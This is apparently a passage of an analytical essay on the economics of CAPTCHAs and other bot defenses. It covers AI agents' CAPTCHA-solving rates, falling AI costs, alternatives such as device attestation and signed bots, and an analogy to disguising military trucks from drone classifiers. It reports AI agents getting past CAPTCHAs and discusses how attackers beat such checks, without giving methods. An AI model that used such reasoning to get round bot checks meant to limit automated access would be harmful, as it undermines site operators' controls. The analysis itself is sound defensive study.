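Newer models solve some CAPTCHAs reliably but still often fail others. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of interactive CAPTCHAs, tested GPT-5.4 on ten types of task on cluttered web pages. The model solved five types every time and averaged 70 percent, but it succeeded only 22 percent of the time on the hardest type. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, September 2026) reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped a bot described in an Anthropic cybersecurity report. The bot used a powerful Claude model to which Anthropic restricts access, according to *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). It went over the same images repeatedly until the challenge expired. This is one transcript, so it doesn't show how often the model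 fails.

A CAPTCHA that works today may not work for long. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes research that simulated a year-long contest in which the CAPTCHA operator changed its images every month and the solver recovered each time. Real CAPTCHAs have also kept changing, from text to images to more complicated tasks, as each type became easy for software.

### How a fixed barrier loses its value

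Software gets cheaper much faster than human labor. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches the score and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies both rates to a CAPTCHA that an AI model can solve for 10 cents today.

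| Years from now | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 | 0.77 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 2 | 0.06 cents | 0.45 cents |
| 3 | 0.005 cents | 0.1 cents |

Software becomes cheaper than the lowest human price of 2010 in less than two years at the faster rate and in about three at the slower rate. The spammer who earns $0.00001 per message has to send 10,000 messages to recover a cost of 10 cents, but only about 60 to recover the cost after it has fallen for two years at the faster rate. To keep spam unprofitable, an email provider would then have to close accounts after less than a hundredth as many messages.

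A harder puzzle only delays this. If it costs 100 times as much to solve, the attacker's cost returns to the old level in about 22 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. To keep the cost constant, the website would every year have to make its puzzles 4.7 to 13 times as expensive for software to solve, without making them harder for people.

The benchmarks behind these rates cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the cost of solving CAPTCHAs may fall at a different rate. The problem remains as long as that cost falls much faster than people get better at solving puzzles.

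### From puzzles to scores, devices and signatures

Websites have therefore looked for costs that don't depend on a task being hard for computers. Each approach puts the burden on different people.

| Defense | What honest visitors bear | What attackers bear |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Time and annoyance | Hired labor or computing |
| Behavioral scoring | Loss of privacy, extra checks after a false alarm | Imitating normal behavior |
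| Proof of work | Waiting, electricity | Computing for every attempt |
| Device attestation | Needing an approved device | Buying many approved devices |
| Signed bots | Little, unless their own software has no signature | Losing anonymity |

Behavioral scoring rates a visitor from information such as browsing history and mouse movements. In 2018 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v3, which returns a score and lets the website decide whether to require a puzzle. This saves most people time, but like other classifiers it produces false alarms, and it can disadvantage people who block tracking.

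Proof of work requires the visitor's computer to finish a calculation that takes time to do but almost none to check. Suppose an attacker rents a processor core for 3 cents an hour. To make each attempt cost $0.001, the calculation would have to take two minutes on that core. An old phone that is four times slower would need eight minutes. The method therefore works best where a tiny cost per attempt is enough, and it burdens people with slow devices most.

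With device attestation, a phone or computer sends a cryptographic statement that it is a genuine, unmodified device. If an attacker opens 10,000 accounts with a $100 phone, the phone adds one cent to the cost of each account. If the website allows only 100 accounts per phone, the phone adds $1 to each. This cost does not fall as AI gets cheaper, because the attacker still has to buy hardware. But attestation doesn't verify who is using the device, and it excludes people whose devices the manufacturer doesn't support.

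Signing addresses a different problem, that many bots now work for legitimate users. The company that runs a bot signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so the website knows whom to charge, limit or block. Sim (2026), writing for the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a shift from blocking robots to verifying what an AI has permission to do. A signature makes a well-behaved bot easier to admit, but the website still has to decide how to treat unsigned visitors.

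### When cost imposition works and when it fails

The case for raising attackers' costs is strongest when abuse earns very little per attempt. If an advertising comment on an obscure blog is worth 0.05 cents to a spammer, a CAPTCHA that costs 0.1 cents to solve makes every comment a loss. Someone posting a single comment will usually accept a ten-second delay, because the comment is worth far more to them than each of a million comments is to a spammer. A small cost can therefore deter spammers without deterring ordinary commenters, even if software passes the test perfectly.

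If small costs drive out inefficient attackers, a few efficient ones should dominate the market for CAPTCHA solutions. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that 5 to 10 of its thousands of customers generated 75 percent of its traffic. This fits the prediction but is only weak evidence for it, because many ordinary businesses also have a few large customers.

Krebs on Security (2012) argued that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated account creation as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. This argument is most convincing when a successful attack is worth a lot. A ticket reseller who makes $50 on a concert ticket will hardly notice paying 0.1 cents, or even $1, to get past a CAPTCHA. Any barrier high enough to stop the reseller would also stop most fans. The ticket seller would do better to reduce the value of a successful attack,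 for example by printing the buyer's name on each ticket.

Both sides can therefore be right about different attackers. It is difficult to measure how much abuse CAPTCHAs prevent because the solving market shows only the attackers who pay, not those who give up. A website could measure this for itself by removing the CAPTCHA for a random share of visitors and comparing the damage between the two groups. CITP also thought the question could be answered in principle, but doubted that the data existed.

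### What carries over to war

An army that disguises its trucks is more like the ticket reseller than the spammer, because each successful trip is worth a lot. Suppose a delivery is worth $500,000 to the army and losing the truck costs it $100,000 (all figures here are invented). A disguise that raises the chance of getting through from 40 to 60 percent is then worth 0.2 × $600,000 = $120,000 per trip. If a classifier forces the army to replace $2,000 worth of paint with a $20,000 cover, the disguise costs ten times as much, but the army will still use it because it costs less than $120,000.

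However, a failed trip costs far more than a failed CAPTCHA. The army should send the truck only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Without the cost of a disguise, this means

p × $500,000 > (1 − p) × $100,000,

or a chance of success above about 17 percent. The defender can therefore deter the trip by destroying more than 83 percent of trucks, regardless of the price of paint. The equilibrium detection rate of 61 percent in the two-detector game would not be enough, even if the defender destroyed every truck it detected.

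Physical production also helps the defender because an army has to paint or cover every truck, while a spammer can copy a program for free. If repainting costs $500 per truck, an army with 1,000 trucks has to spend $500,000 each time a new version of the classifier makes the old pattern useless. The defender pays for the update once and can copy the software to all its drones. Paint and labor are also unlikely to become 13 times cheaper every year. Even lithium batteries, which power many drones, have fallen in price only one-eighteenth as fast as AI, according to Roodman and Bye. AI may still make it much cheaper to design a new disguise.

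The cost comparison can also work against the defender, as it does when Russia's cheap decoy drones draw expensive interceptor missiles.

Bot operators have many more chances to probe a classifier than truck crews disguising their vehicles from a drone. An operator learns within seconds whether an attempt passed, and in 2010 the CAPTCHA-solving industry could handle about a million a day. A truck crew whose disguise fails may not get a second attempt, although its army could test disguises in private if it captured a drone carrying the classifier.

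State budgets weaken the break-even rule, because a government may continue an attack that loses money if the military objective matters enough. Outsiders don't know V and have no market price from which to estimate it. Higher costs can still limit how much the army achieves with what it has. If the defender destroys half of the trucks on each trip, a truck completes an average of one successful trip before it is lost. If the share destroyed rises to three-quarters, the average falls to a third. Without replacements, an army with 1,000 trucks would then deliver about 333 loads instead of 1,000.
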